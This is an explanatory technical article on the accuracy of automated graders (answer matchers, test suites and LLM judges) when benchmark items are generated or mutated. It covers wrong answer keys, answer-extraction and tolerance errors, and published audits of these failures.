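# How reliable automated graders are on generated and mutated evaluation items

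## Graders, and three kinds of evaluation item

An evaluation of an AI system gives the system a set of tasks and scores its responses. For language models, a machine often does the scoring. *Best Practice* (2026) defines an evaluation as automated when no person directly judges the correctness of individual items. The paper is by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

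A grader is the procedure that turns a response into a score. It may be a rule that compares two numbers, a set of tests that runs a program, or a second language model with marking instructions. All of these make mistakes, and their mistakes become part of the published result. Evaluators can check a grader by comparing its scores with human scores, usually on questions written by people. They often then use it on questions written by a program or a model, or on altered versions of old questions. A grader that passed the check may be less accurate on these questions, by an amount that depends on the grader and on what has changed.

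### How one response gets its score

A benchmark is a set of test questions used to compare AI systems. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as consisting of prompts, expected outputs and a scoring function. An item is one prompt together with whatever the scoring function needs to grade the response, usually a stored reference (the answer key).

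An example item is "A dairy fills 14 cans with 12 litres of milk each and sells 96 litres. How many litres are left?" The answer key is 72. A model responds with two lines of working and ends with "so 72 litres are left".

The grader cannot compare that whole text with "72", so it first has to extract the final answer. Many evaluators make this easier by telling the model to put its answer in a marked box. The program in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) takes the last box in the response, because a model may revise its answer along the way. Without a box, traditional rules usually pick the last number in the text, and *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) notes that this introduces errors. The grader may then clean up the extracted string, for example by removing spaces and converting capitals to lowercase, before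 comparing it with the key. A match scores 1 and a mismatch 0. The published accuracy is the average score over all items.

A grader sometimes returns no verdict because it crashes or runs out of time. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) counts these failures separately from rejections. Otherwise, a grader that crashed on every wrong answer would get credit for rejecting them all. Responses can also be invalid, and *CompassVerifier* (2025) puts those in a separate class.

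### Answer matchers, test suites and LLM judges

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) sort graders by what they use to grade a response: a reference answer, the result of running the response, or a language model's judgment.

An answer matcher does the extraction and comparison described above. The hard part is deciding which answers count as equal. If the key is 1/2 and the response ends in 0.5, comparing characters rejects the answer, while comparing values accepts it. Developers can add numerical tolerances or symbolic algebra, but a fixed rule will not settle every case. *AutoVerifier* (2026) points out that equivalence can depend on the question and the scoring criterion. For example, 0.33 is a correct answer for one third if the question asks for two decimal places, but not if it asks for the exact value.

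For code, the answer key is a test suite. Suppose an item asks for a function that returns the second-largest number in a list, and the suite has two tests: the list 3, 1, 2 should give 2, and the list 10, 7, 8 should give 8. A correct function passes both, but so does one that returns the last number in the list. If the suite also has a test in which 5, 5, 4 should give 4, a function that returns 5 fails, even though the item doesn't specify how to treat ties. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI company's engineers, recommends that the task description make clear everything the grader checks and that each task come with a reference solution known to pass. Running the reference solution would expose a suite that rejects the author's own correct program, but it would not reveal that the suite accepts a function that returns the last number.

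Many responses contain neither a final answer to match nor a program to run, so evaluators use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the response and gives a verdict, with or without an answer key. The judge often uses a rubric, a written list of scoring criteria. Suppose a customer asks about a refund, and the rubric requires the reply to name the day the money will arrive. A judge may wrongly accept "Your refund will arrive soon" because it mentions arrival, or wrongly reject "You will have it by Friday" because it lacks an apology, which the rubric never asked for. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) calls the first mistake partial satisfaction and the second requirement expansion.

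The choice between the families depends partly on convenience. In Anthropic's comparison, code-based graders are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject a valid response that takes an unexpected form. Model-based graders can handle free text, but they cost more, can give different verdicts on different runs, and need to be calibrated against human graders. An item can use several graders. For example, a solution to a coding task might have to pass both the task's tests and a second grader's check of code quality.

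### Where the items come from

A curated item is one that people wrote or selected and then checked one by one. The dairy question would be curated if a teacher wrote it and a colleague solved it. A generated item comes from a program or a model, and people check only a sample of the output, or none of it. A mutated item is an existing item that has been changed, for example by replacing its numbers, paraphrasing it or adding a condition.

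Chen and colleagues describe both generation and mutation with one formula, T(D), where D is a benchmark with its prompts, keys and scoring function, and T is a transformation that produces each new edition. T mutates the items in D, or creates items from scratch if D is empty. T can also change the scoring function. An evaluator who changes only the prompts and keys keeps a grader that somebody checked on D.

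T takes many forms. GSM-Symbolic, one of the benchmarks in that survey, turns school mathematics problems into templates and fills the blanks with random values. DyVal builds a random graph of calculations and converts it by rule into a question in words, whose answer is the value at the root. Larger graphs make harder questions. Other systems prompt a language model to rewrite existing questions in the same style or at a different level of difficulty.

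The reason researchers give most often for generating or mutating items is contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. Developers train language models on text from the internet, where benchmarks are also published, so a model may have seen a question together with its answer. If it has, its score partly reflects memory. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) describes the remedy as a "dynamic" benchmark, which keeps adding new or modified items that are meant to be absent from training data. *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (2025) mutates a code benchmark for this reason. New curated items are an alternative. According to *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), LiveBench issues questions every month from recent papers, news articles and datasets. But Chen and colleagues note that collecting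 such material typically takes a lot of human work.

Cost is another motive. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, has about 14,000 questions in 57 fields. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) call manual review of every item in benchmarks of that size prohibitively expensive. In its developer documentation, Anthropic advises customers to prefer many automatically graded questions over a few hand-graded ones, even if each gives a slightly weaker signal. Generation also extends coverage. A program can produce the same problem at twenty levels of difficulty, or vary one condition while keeping the rest fixed. Few human authors would have the patience to do this.

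Evaluators give up checking each item individually. *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (2025) objects that the accuracy of dynamically generated items is hard to verify, and generates its own items with code that can confirm them.

### Four places where an error can enter

A program might mutate the dairy question by drawing new numbers and adding a condition. In the new version, the dairy fills 15 cans with 11 litres each, sells 96 litres and gives half of the rest to a neighbour. How many litres are left? The cans hold 165 litres, 69 remain after the sale, and the right answer is 34.5.

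The answer key may be wrong. If the program recalculates the answer with the new numbers but leaves out the neighbour, it stores 69, and a model that answers correctly gets a zero.

Extraction can fail even when the answer key is correct. If a model writes "34.5 litres are left, a little over 3 cans", a rule that takes the last number extracts 3 instead of 34.5.

The grader next compares the model's answer with the key. If the model ends with 69/2 and the key is 34.5, a character comparison finds no match, although the two are equal. The original question had a whole-number answer, so an evaluator who tested the matcher on that question would probably have missed this failure.

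An LLM judge could handle all these forms and still make mistakes, such as accepting "about 35 litres" as close enough. A judge without an answer key has to solve the problem itself, and if it overlooks the new condition, it will accept 69.

A reviewer who reads only the question and its key can find the stored 69. The other faults appear only after models have answered. Similarly, Truong and colleagues say that in benchmarks in general, improper grading takes more work to detect than a faulty question or key, because reviewers have to look at model outputs too.

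### Counting the errors

A positive verdict means that the grader marks the answer as correct or, in an evaluation that looks for a behaviour such as deception, reports the behaviour as present. A false positive is a positive verdict that should have been negative, and a false negative is the reverse. False positives make a model look better than it is on a mathematics test, but worse than it is on a test for deception.

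The following table uses invented numbers for 200 responses to a mathematics test.

| | Truly correct | Truly wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive verdict | 108 (true positives) | 8 (false positives) | 116 |
| Negative verdict | 12 (false negatives) | 72 (true negatives) | 84 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Sensitivity, the share of truly correct responses that get a positive verdict, is 108 of 120, or 90%. Specificity, the share of truly wrong responses that get a negative verdict, is 72 of 80, also 90%. The model's true accuracy is 120 out of 200, or 60%. Measured by the grader's verdicts, it is 116 out of 200, or 58%.

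If p is the true accuracy, then

reported accuracy = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

With the numbers above, this gives 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. Gupta and Joshi write the same relation in terms of error rates. The reported value is J times the true value, plus the false positive rate, where J is 1 minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. Here J is 0.8, so a true gap of 10 points between two models shrinks to a reported gap of 8. This holds only if the grader's error rates are the same for both models.

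### Altering the response to test the grader

Mutating an item changes what the model has to answer. Researchers also mutate responses while keeping the question the same, to test the grader. The technique comes from metamorphic testing, a method for checking software when there is no reliable way to tell whether an individual output is right. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the tester runs the program on several related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be.

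Xin applies this to answer matchers by rewriting a correct answer in a way that is guaranteed to preserve its mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop after 72. If a matcher rejects the rewritten answer, that is a certified false negative, and no person needs to adjudicate. Likewise, if the answer is changed to 73 and the matcher accepts it, that is a certified false positive.

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) test LLM judges in *Judge Reliability Harness* by rewriting a response so that it clearly violates the rubric, which should reverse the verdict. They also add blank lines, paraphrase the text, or make it longer or shorter with the same content, none of which should change the verdict. They submit identical copies as well, to see whether the scores agree. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, object to using one fixed list of changes for every judge. For example, formatting is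 irrelevant to factual faithfulness but relevant to professionalism, and added detail should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage.

Changes that should not affect a grader's verdict test its consistency (whether it repeats the verdict) but not its validity (whether the verdict is right). A grader that marks every response as correct is perfectly consistent but cannot tell correct responses from incorrect ones. However, if two equivalent responses get different yes-or-no verdicts, at least one verdict is wrong.

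Good results on mutated responses are weak evidence about mutated items, however. The altered responses all belong to the old questions.

### What changes when the items change

Distribution shift is a difference between the items and responses used to check a grader and those it now grades. New items can shift three things.

Changing the questions can affect each kind of grader differently. A simple answer matcher doesn't use the question, so a harder or stranger one affects it only through the answers. Its tolerance may still be wrong for the new questions, even if it suited the old ones. An LLM judge does use the question, and may make more mistakes when the question is difficult or resembles a familiar problem with one condition altered. A test suite is written for a specific programming task, so a new task needs new tests, and their quality has to be checked again.

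The mix of right and wrong responses may change even if the grader's sensitivity and specificity do not. Suppose the mutated items are harder and the model gets only 40 out of 200 right. The grader from the table gives positive verdicts to 36 of those 40 and to 16 of the 160 wrong responses, so it reports 26% accuracy when the true figure is 20%. That overstates accuracy by 6 points, whereas the grader understated it by 2 points on the old items. The share of its positive verdicts that are correct falls from 93% to 69%.

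The form of the responses may also change. Answers that used to be whole numbers may become fractions, or the working may get longer and contain more numbers for an extraction rule to pick up. Answer matchers are the most vulnerable to these changes. Test suites are mostly unaffected by how a program is written, as long as it runs and has the expected interface. LLM judges fall in between, and the layout and length tests by Dev and colleagues check for this sensitivity to form.

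These changes tend to occur together, which makes a lower score on mutated items hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues warn that a drop may occur because memorised answers no longer help or because the items are harder. Grader error may also lower the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. For mutated items, that means a sample of responses to mutated items.

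To measure the effect of an item's origin directly, a researcher would use the same grader and answering models on items of two origins and have people establish the ground truth for both sets. Few studies do this. More often, the error rates for curated items come from one study and those for generated or mutated items from another, with different models and answer keys, so the effect of origin can only be inferred.

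## When the answer key is wrong

If the answer key is wrong, the grader gives the wrong mark even when it extracts and compares perfectly.

Suppose 5 of the 100 questions in a test have wrong keys. A model that answers all 100 correctly scores 95. A weaker model gets only 92 of the other 95 right, but on 4 of the 5 bad questions it makes the same mistake as whoever wrote the key, so it scores 96. In general,

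reported accuracy = (1 − e) × p + e × q,

where e is the share of wrong keys, p is the model's accuracy on questions with correct keys, and q is how often its answer matches a wrong key.

Such errors matter most when the best models all score close to full marks, as they do on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. According to Truong and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before the benchmark's faulty questions were revised, and second afterwards.

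The answer key for a generated or mutated item can come from a program that computes the answer, a model that writes it, or the original item.

### Keys computed by a program

For GSM-Symbolic (2024), an early set of problems with varied numbers, people wrote 100 templates, and a program recalculates the answer key whenever the numbers change. In *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads an existing problem and writes the template, the generator that draws the numbers, and the program that computes the key.

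Their simplest example starts from "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob. How many remain?" The generator draws a starting number n and a number to give away k, and the program returns n − k. The generator must keep k below n. Otherwise it could draw 5 and 8, and the program would store −3 as the answer, even though Alice can't give away 8 apples when she has 5. A model that pointed out the problem would get no credit.

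New numbers can also change which calculation is right. For example, an invented question could ask, "A school takes 120 pupils on a trip in buses with 40 seats. How many buses does it need?" The answer is 3. Three programs could compute it, but they give different answers when the number of pupils changes to 130.

| Answer program | 120 pupils | 130 pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Divide | 3 | 3.25 |
| Divide and round down | 3 | 3 |
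| Divide and round up | 3 | 4 |

Only the last program is right, because the remaining ten pupils need a bus too. Cheng and colleagues require every program for this kind of variant to reproduce the known answer from the original numbers, but all three bus programs would pass that check. A developer could make all the keys correct by restricting the generator to multiples of 40, but then no variant would test whether a model rounds up.

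A person who solves the new question would notice an error in the answer key. Cheng and colleagues had six auditors with doctoral-level training in science and mathematics solve 220 competition items without seeing the code, then compare their answers with the program's. Most of the items came from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The auditors accepted all 220, of which 209 were new variants and 11 restated the original. With no errors in 209, the error rate for new variants is below 1.4% with 95% confidence. Variants of one problem share a program, so they can share a mistake. If each of the 149 original problems counts only once, the bound rises to 2.0%.

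Across 16 models, average accuracy fell from 84.5% on the original AIME 2024 problems to 70.3% on the variants. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to the models' familiarity with the original problems. Wrong answer keys could also produce such a drop, and they would be hard to rule out without the audit.

There is much less evidence on the older numeric-variant sets. Cheng and colleagues compare their method with GSM-Symbolic and five other sets, including Functional MATH and RV-Bench, by who wrote the templates, how much of the source the templates cover and whether new items can be drawn on demand. The comparison does not include error rates for the answer keys.

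### When there is no known answer to reproduce

Cheng and colleagues also make problems harder by changing the calculation, for example by having Alice buy more apples after the gift. The original answer no longer applies, so a language model checks the new answer, which comes from a program. The model judges five proposed answers to the new question in shuffled order. Two are the program's answer and three are slightly altered versions of it. The model is expected to accept the program's answer and reject the altered ones, and the question passes if at least four of the five verdicts are as expected.

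If the program is wrong and the judge knows the true answer, the judge will normally reject all five. Only three of those rejections are expected, and a question needs four expected verdicts to pass, so it fails. A judge that guessed at random would still pass a question 6 times in 32, or about 19% of the time. Requiring all five expected verdicts would reduce this to about 3%. Cheng and colleagues compared the two thresholds with human judgments on 50 AIME items. The four-verdict rule accepted one bad item and rejected three good ones, while the five-verdict rule accepted no bad items but rejected fourteen good ones. They chose the four-verdict rule and relied on human auditors to catch the bad items it missed. They do not say how many of the 50 items were bad, so the results don't show how often the four-verdict rule accepts a bad item.

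GPT-5 both wrote the programs and judged the answers. If it misread a question the same way both times, the wrong answer key would pass.

The human auditors found many more faults among the harder problems than among the simple variants. Of 2,299 harder problems that had passed the automatic checks, they accepted 1,733, or 75.4%. Some of the rejected problems had programs that mishandled the boundary between whole numbers and fractions, as in the bus example. Others had wording that could be read two ways, or numbers that made the problem trivial. Repairs raised the share of usable problems to 95.1%. Before repairs, the auditors accepted 63 of 70 problems derived from one AIME paper, but only 155 of 244 derived from AMO-Bench, a collection of olympiad problems. They accepted 27 of 50 in a separate AMO-Bench pool, which contained only the candidate that a model had ranked hardest for each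 original problem.

### Keys written by a model

Some questions have no answer that code can compute. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) had a model write tests of personality, political views and stated goals. For agreeableness, for example, the model wrote thousands of statements that an agreeable person would endorse and thousands that such a person would reject. Each statement's label came from the instruction used to generate it. A second model then estimated how likely each label was to be correct, and the researchers kept up to 500 statements per label, choosing those whose labels it rated most likely to be correct.

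Crowdworkers checked more than 100 examples from each of 133 such datasets, with three workers per example. By majority vote, 95.5% of the labels were correct (the paper's introduction gives 95.7%) and 94.5% were unambiguous. These figures cover only examples that passed filtering, which favours statements that are easy to label. The workers noticed that most examples tested strong versions of a behaviour and quality was lower on complex topics.

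Writing an exam question is more demanding, because the model also has to solve it. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Each model returned the question, the answer key and a short explanation together. Automatic checks then screened for formatting faults, and a judge model screened for ambiguous questions and incorrect keys. Of 16,669 questions, 14,893 passed. The share removed ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5-mini to 14.1% for a Qwen3 model.

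Two people then rated 150 questions, 25 from each of six models, and completed the ratings for 146. At least one rater found a fatal flaw in 5 of the 146, or 3.4%. Zheng and colleagues deliberately sampled questions of different quality levels, so the 3.4% is not an estimate for the whole collection.

The raters gave the same verdict on fatal flaws for 97.3% of the questions. But they considered most questions free of fatal flaws, so high agreement was almost guaranteed. The published numbers imply that there was only one question both raters flagged. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.32. For ratings of the key's correctness on a five-point scale, alpha was only 0.02. Zheng and colleagues therefore base their quantitative results on the fatal-flaw label alone, and the audit provides little evidence about how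 many keys were wrong.

A model might also score well against a wrong key because a related model wrote the key and both have the same misconception. In the English computer science questions, GPT models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on questions from their own family than on the rest, while Claude models scored 9.1 points lower on theirs. Zheng and colleagues caution that some families may write harder questions, so these gaps do not measure shared mistakes.

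### Keys carried over from the original

An evaluator who paraphrases a question or converts it to another format can often keep the original answer key. This works only if the key was right and the change did not affect the answer.

Even small changes to a question can make its answer key wrong. Truong and colleagues found questions in MMLU where someone had cut five answer options to four and removed the correct one. In ThaiExam, a set of Thai school and professional exams, one question asks how many nouns a passage contains. The answer is seven, but the text-recognition software apparently misread the Thai numeral for seven as the similar one for three, so the option marked correct now reads "3 nouns".

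If the original answer key is wrong, every copy has the same error. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched 20,986 items from seven benchmarks for wrong labels. They found that errors from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, reappear in later benchmarks, sometimes in many generated variants.

Converting a question to multiple choice can compound an error in its answer key. The multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH that Land and Bikel examined keep the original answers and use models' mistakes as the wrong options. If the original answer is wrong, those apparent mistakes may include the correct one, which the new version then lists as a wrong option.

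Checking a program against the original answer does not prevent it from inheriting errors either, because when that answer is wrong, a program passes only if it reproduces the error. GSM8K is known to contain wrong answers, yet Cheng and colleagues obtained a program that matched the stored answer for each of its 1,319 problems on the first attempt. Some of those programs have presumably inherited a mistake. Their auditors did not review the GSM8K variants.

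Errors inherited from a template come in clusters. If 3 of 100 templates give a wrong key whatever numbers are filled in, and each template produces 50 questions, the benchmark has 150 wrong keys. An auditor can find all three faults by checking one question from each template, and correcting a template fixes all 50 of its questions.

### Labels that follow a rule but miss the question

Some labels follow the rule that produced them but are still the wrong answer. Land and Bikel found this most often in benchmarks that test LLM judges, where each item has a request and two or more responses, and the key names the best one.

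RM-Bench builds its chat items by taking a good response and inserting factual errors into a copy. The key is always the response without the errors. The benchmark also varies the style of both responses, and its hard version pairs a very short correct response with a detailed flawed one. The short response may leave out so much that the flawed one is more useful. Land and Bikel's method flagged 15% of the easy chat items as suspicious and 32% of the hard ones. The easy and hard items come from the same kind of source and differ in style, so this is close to a direct comparison of two mutations. However, the flags depend on which response other models prefer, so if those models favour long answers, their bias accounts for some of the difference.

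Another group of items, in RewardBench 2, uses programs to check whether a response obeys a precise instruction. If a user asks for a summary in exactly three sentences, the program accepts three empty sentences and rejects a good summary in four. Land and Bikel's method flagged 21% of the items in this group.

### Finding suspicious keys from model answers

Both teams use models' existing answers to decide which questions people should review. If strong models tend to miss a question that weak models get "right", the key may be wrong.

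Benchmarks commonly summarise a model by its average score. If that average captures everything the benchmark measures about a model, a better model should be more likely to answer any given question correctly, and results on any two questions should not be negatively correlated. Truong and colleagues have an expert review the questions that break this pattern. Reviewers examined the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine curated benchmarks, and in the benchmark where the method did best, 84% of them were faulty. On GSM8K, the reviewer found 16 faulty questions that an earlier revision had missed. Some GSM8K keys treat percentage growth as if it added the same amount each year. The method does not separate wrong keys from ambiguous questions or formatting mismatches, so the reviewer must identify the cause.

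Land and Bikel use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the properties of questions together. They model the chance that a model's answer matches the key as

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape, so the chance of matching the key goes from c, which allows for guessing, to d for an arbitrarily strong model. For a sound item, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each item with d set to 1 and again with d set to 0. If the second curve fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the key, and the item is suspicious.

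The study used answers from 114 models. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those with more than one defensible answer, 95% had wrong keys. People could not review some 20,000 items, so GPT-5.4 provided the reference verdicts after weighing arguments from models on both sides. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Removing it from that group hardly changed the ranking of items, but this does not rule out a mistake that most strong models share.

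The same data can reveal models with an unusually high rate of agreement with wrong keys, which is q in the formula at the start of this section. On suspicious preference items, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score responses, agreed with the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the benchmark data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the developers have not released the training data.

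Both methods are harder to use on new items, because a question that a program has just generated has no answers yet, and an evaluator would first have to run a panel of models on it. Truong and colleagues recommend using answers from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations. When Land and Bikel reduced their panel from 114 models to 7, precision among the 100 most suspicious items fell from 98% to 71%.

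A correct key can also look wrong if strong models make the same mistake. Land and Bikel saw this pattern in GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, where weak models guessed and strong models chose the same plausible wrong option. Mutated items may well lead to such shared mistakes. In two examples from Cheng and colleagues, a model solved the original problem, then applied part of that solution to a variant where it no longer worked. If most strong models did the same, their answers would make a correct key look wrong.

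### How often curated keys are wrong

Human authors make many mistakes too. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2025) re-annotated part of MMLU and estimated that about 6% of questions contain errors. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems, addressing errors in 42% of them.

| Items | Who checked them | What counted as a fault | Share |
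|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written personality and opinion statements, after filtering | Three crowdworkers each | Wrong label | 4.5% |
| Model-written exam questions | Two raters | Fatal flaw, according to either | 3.4% |
| Competition problems with new numbers or wording | Experts who solved them | Any fault | 0 of 209 |
| Harder versions of competition problems, before repair | Experts who solved them | Any fault | 24.6% |
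| GSM8K (curated) | Reviewers in an earlier revision | Ambiguous question or wrong key | 8.8% |
| MMLU (curated) | Re-annotators | Any error | about 6% |
| FrontierMath (curated) | Epoch AI | Errors addressed in the update | 42% |

These sets can't be ranked by the last column because the checks counted different things. GSM8K alone has several error rates. Truong and colleagues cite a rate of about 5%, but the labels they use to test their method mark 88 of 997 questions (8.8%) as invalid. When they examined the first 100 questions and included cases where the grader rejected a correct answer because of its format, they found about 30 invalid questions, of which only about one had a wrong key.

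The sets also differ in difficulty. Most people can tell whether an agreeable person would endorse a statement, but few can check a FrontierMath problem. Some developers had discarded their least reliable items before the audit, and users have had years to report mistakes in older benchmarks.

Perez and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison because they had crowdworkers assess model-written and human-written datasets side by side. The model-written datasets were nearly as good as the human-written ones, and sometimes better. This result applies to multiple-choice questions about behaviour, whose answer keys do not require difficult calculations.

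Cheng and colleagues indirectly compared faults in the original questions of GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, with faults in rewritten variants. They counted the questions that both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got wrong, on the assumption that such questions are often faulty. The share fell from 2.12% for the originals to 0.76% for the variants, which suggests that rewriting removed some faults. But GPT-5 also wrote the programs that produced the variants' answer keys. If it misread a problem in the same way when writing the program and when answering the question, its answer would match the wrong key and the count would miss the error.

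## Rule-based matching of answers

Even with a correct answer key, an answer matcher can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. The matcher follows fixed rules, so its accuracy depends on the form and size of the answers it compares, and a mutation can change both.

Much of the evidence comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding it for correct answers and use the same kinds of matchers to check its answers.

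### How an answer can fail at each step

A matcher extracts the final answer, normalises it and compares it with the answer key. In tests for the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), one of five matchers dropped the exponent when extracting a boxed a², so it could reject a correct answer. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that the choice of extraction method alone can change scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

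Normalising removes differences that should not matter, such as spaces and dollar signs. Rules that remove too little treat "1/2" and "1/2." as different answers. Removing too much causes false positives. For example, a rule that deletes unit names makes "3 hours" and "3 minutes" identical.

The simplest method compares the model's answer with the answer key as text. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example in which each of seven islands has treasure with probability 1/5, and the question asks for the probability that exactly four do. The key is 448/15625. A model answered 0.028672, which is the same number, but the text comparison rejected it.

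A numerical comparison would accept that answer, because it converts the answer and the key to numbers and checks whether they are close enough. But the tolerance may be wide enough to accept 10,001 when the key is 10,000. Some matchers also try the key multiplied and divided by 100, to allow for percentages, so they accept 50 for a key of 0.5 even if the question asked for a weight in kilograms.

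A symbolic comparison uses algebra software to check whether two expressions are equal, for example by subtracting one from the other and simplifying. The software must first parse the notation. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a matcher that rejected an answer equivalent to the key on a question about the diagonals of a polygon with n sides. The key used the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, and the model wrote out the formula, n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. The matcher also rejected 45° for an angle of π/4.

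Many matchers try these comparisons in turn and accept the answer as soon as one succeeds. Adding a comparison can therefore remove false negatives but also introduce false positives.

### An audit of four matchers

In a single-author preprint from September 2026, Xin applied the meaning-preserving rewrites described earlier to 4,990 answer keys. The audit also included changes that make an answer wrong, and others, such as adding a unit, that may or may not fall within a matcher's stated scope. It covered 43 kinds of change and produced 307,420 verdicts.

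Two of the four matchers were settings of Math-Verify, an open-source library from the AI company Hugging Face. One reads LaTeX, the notation used to typeset formulas, and the other reads plain expressions. The third, a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project, standardises the format of both answers and compares them as text. The fourth was a cascade that compares answers as text, then as numbers, then symbolically.

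Xin scored each matcher only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to support. All of these rewrites are correct, so a perfect matcher would accept 100% of them.

| Matcher | Rewrites scored | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

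The cascade accepted every rewrite except those that made it crash, and 52% of the crashes came from unreduced fractions, such as 2/4 in place of 1/2. The model loses a mark if the evaluation program scores a crash as 0. The comparison rules worked, so the developer needs to repair the code that reads the answer.

Hugging Face had previously reported that one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own answer keys, and blamed difficulties in reading LaTeX. Xin found that a simpler cause, whitespace and punctuation, accounted for 93.0% of failures in the LaTeX setting of Math-Verify, 74.1% in the plain setting and 50.3% for the string normaliser. Both settings of Math-Verify accepted a fraction but rejected it when a full stop was added.

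Those percentages partly reflect the design of the test, because about half of the rewrites changed whitespace or punctuation. The LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of these 15,704 rewrites and 37.5% of the rewritten sets, but there were only 634 rewritten sets, so they contributed few failures. Models do not produce each kind of rewrite equally often, and Xin does not estimate the effect on any model's score.

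The results for Math-Verify may also be worse than developers would get in practice. Xin does not say whether the LaTeX answers included the markers that show where a formula begins and ends. CAMEL-AI's *camel.verifiers.math verifier* has an option to add them so that Math-Verify reads the formula properly. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment* turns on both LaTeX and plain extraction for the model's response, whereas Xin tested them separately. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* calls it crucial to put the key in a box before Math-Verify reads it, because reading the bare key can change the expression.

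Settings matter, though, as Math-Verify's two settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the same rewrites. Acceptance of boxed answers ranged from 0% for the string normaliser to 75.1% for the LaTeX setting. Xin did not count these rejections as errors because some matchers expect another program to extract the answer first. Xin recommends that evaluators report the matcher's name, version and extraction settings with every score.

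### The same matchers on real and synthetic keys

Xin created 2,000 of the 4,990 keys synthetically, because sets and intervals appeared in only 0.1% of keys from existing datasets. The rest came from GSM8K, MATH and a larger collection called Big-Math. Xin also reports how many rewrites each matcher accepted without the synthetic keys.

| Matcher | All keys | Existing datasets only | Change in points |
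|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 87.8% | −7.4 |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 88.3% | +1.0 |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 84.1% | +4.2 |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 57.5% | +3.7 |

The string normaliser leads by 7.9 points on all keys but trails the cascade by 0.5 points on keys from existing datasets, and the gap between the best and worst matcher shrinks from about 41 points to 31. So neither the order nor the size of the differences is preserved, although Xin says both are. Xin does not say how many rewrites the second column is based on, so the half-point difference may be due to chance.

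The string normaliser's lead on all keys also depends on the scoring rule. It rejected 2,696 rewrites involving sets and unreduced fractions, but Xin did not count these against it because they are outside its stated scope. The cascade crashed on the same rewrites, and all of them count against it because its stated scope includes them. If they counted against both matchers, the string normaliser would accept 87.0% and the cascade 87.3%.

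This is close to a direct test of whether an answer key's origin affects a matcher, because only the keys changed. But no model answered any questions, and Xin wrote the synthetic keys to include answer forms that are rare in existing datasets. The results therefore show the effect of a different mix of answer forms. Generated items whose keys have the same forms as the old ones need not change how a matcher performs.

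### Large keys and relative tolerance

Xin also tested wrong answers that differed from the key by one. Three of the matchers rejected all of them. The cascade rejected all 1,081 answers whose keys were below 10,000 but accepted all 206 whose keys were 10,000 or more.

The cause is the rule for comparing numbers. The cascade accepts an answer a for a key k if

|a − k| ≤ r × |k|,

where r is the relative tolerance, here 0.0001. If the answer is off by one, the left side is 1, so the matcher accepts it whenever |k| is at least 1/r, or 10,000. The permitted error keeps growing with the key. For a key of 500 it is 0.05, and for a key of one million it is 100.

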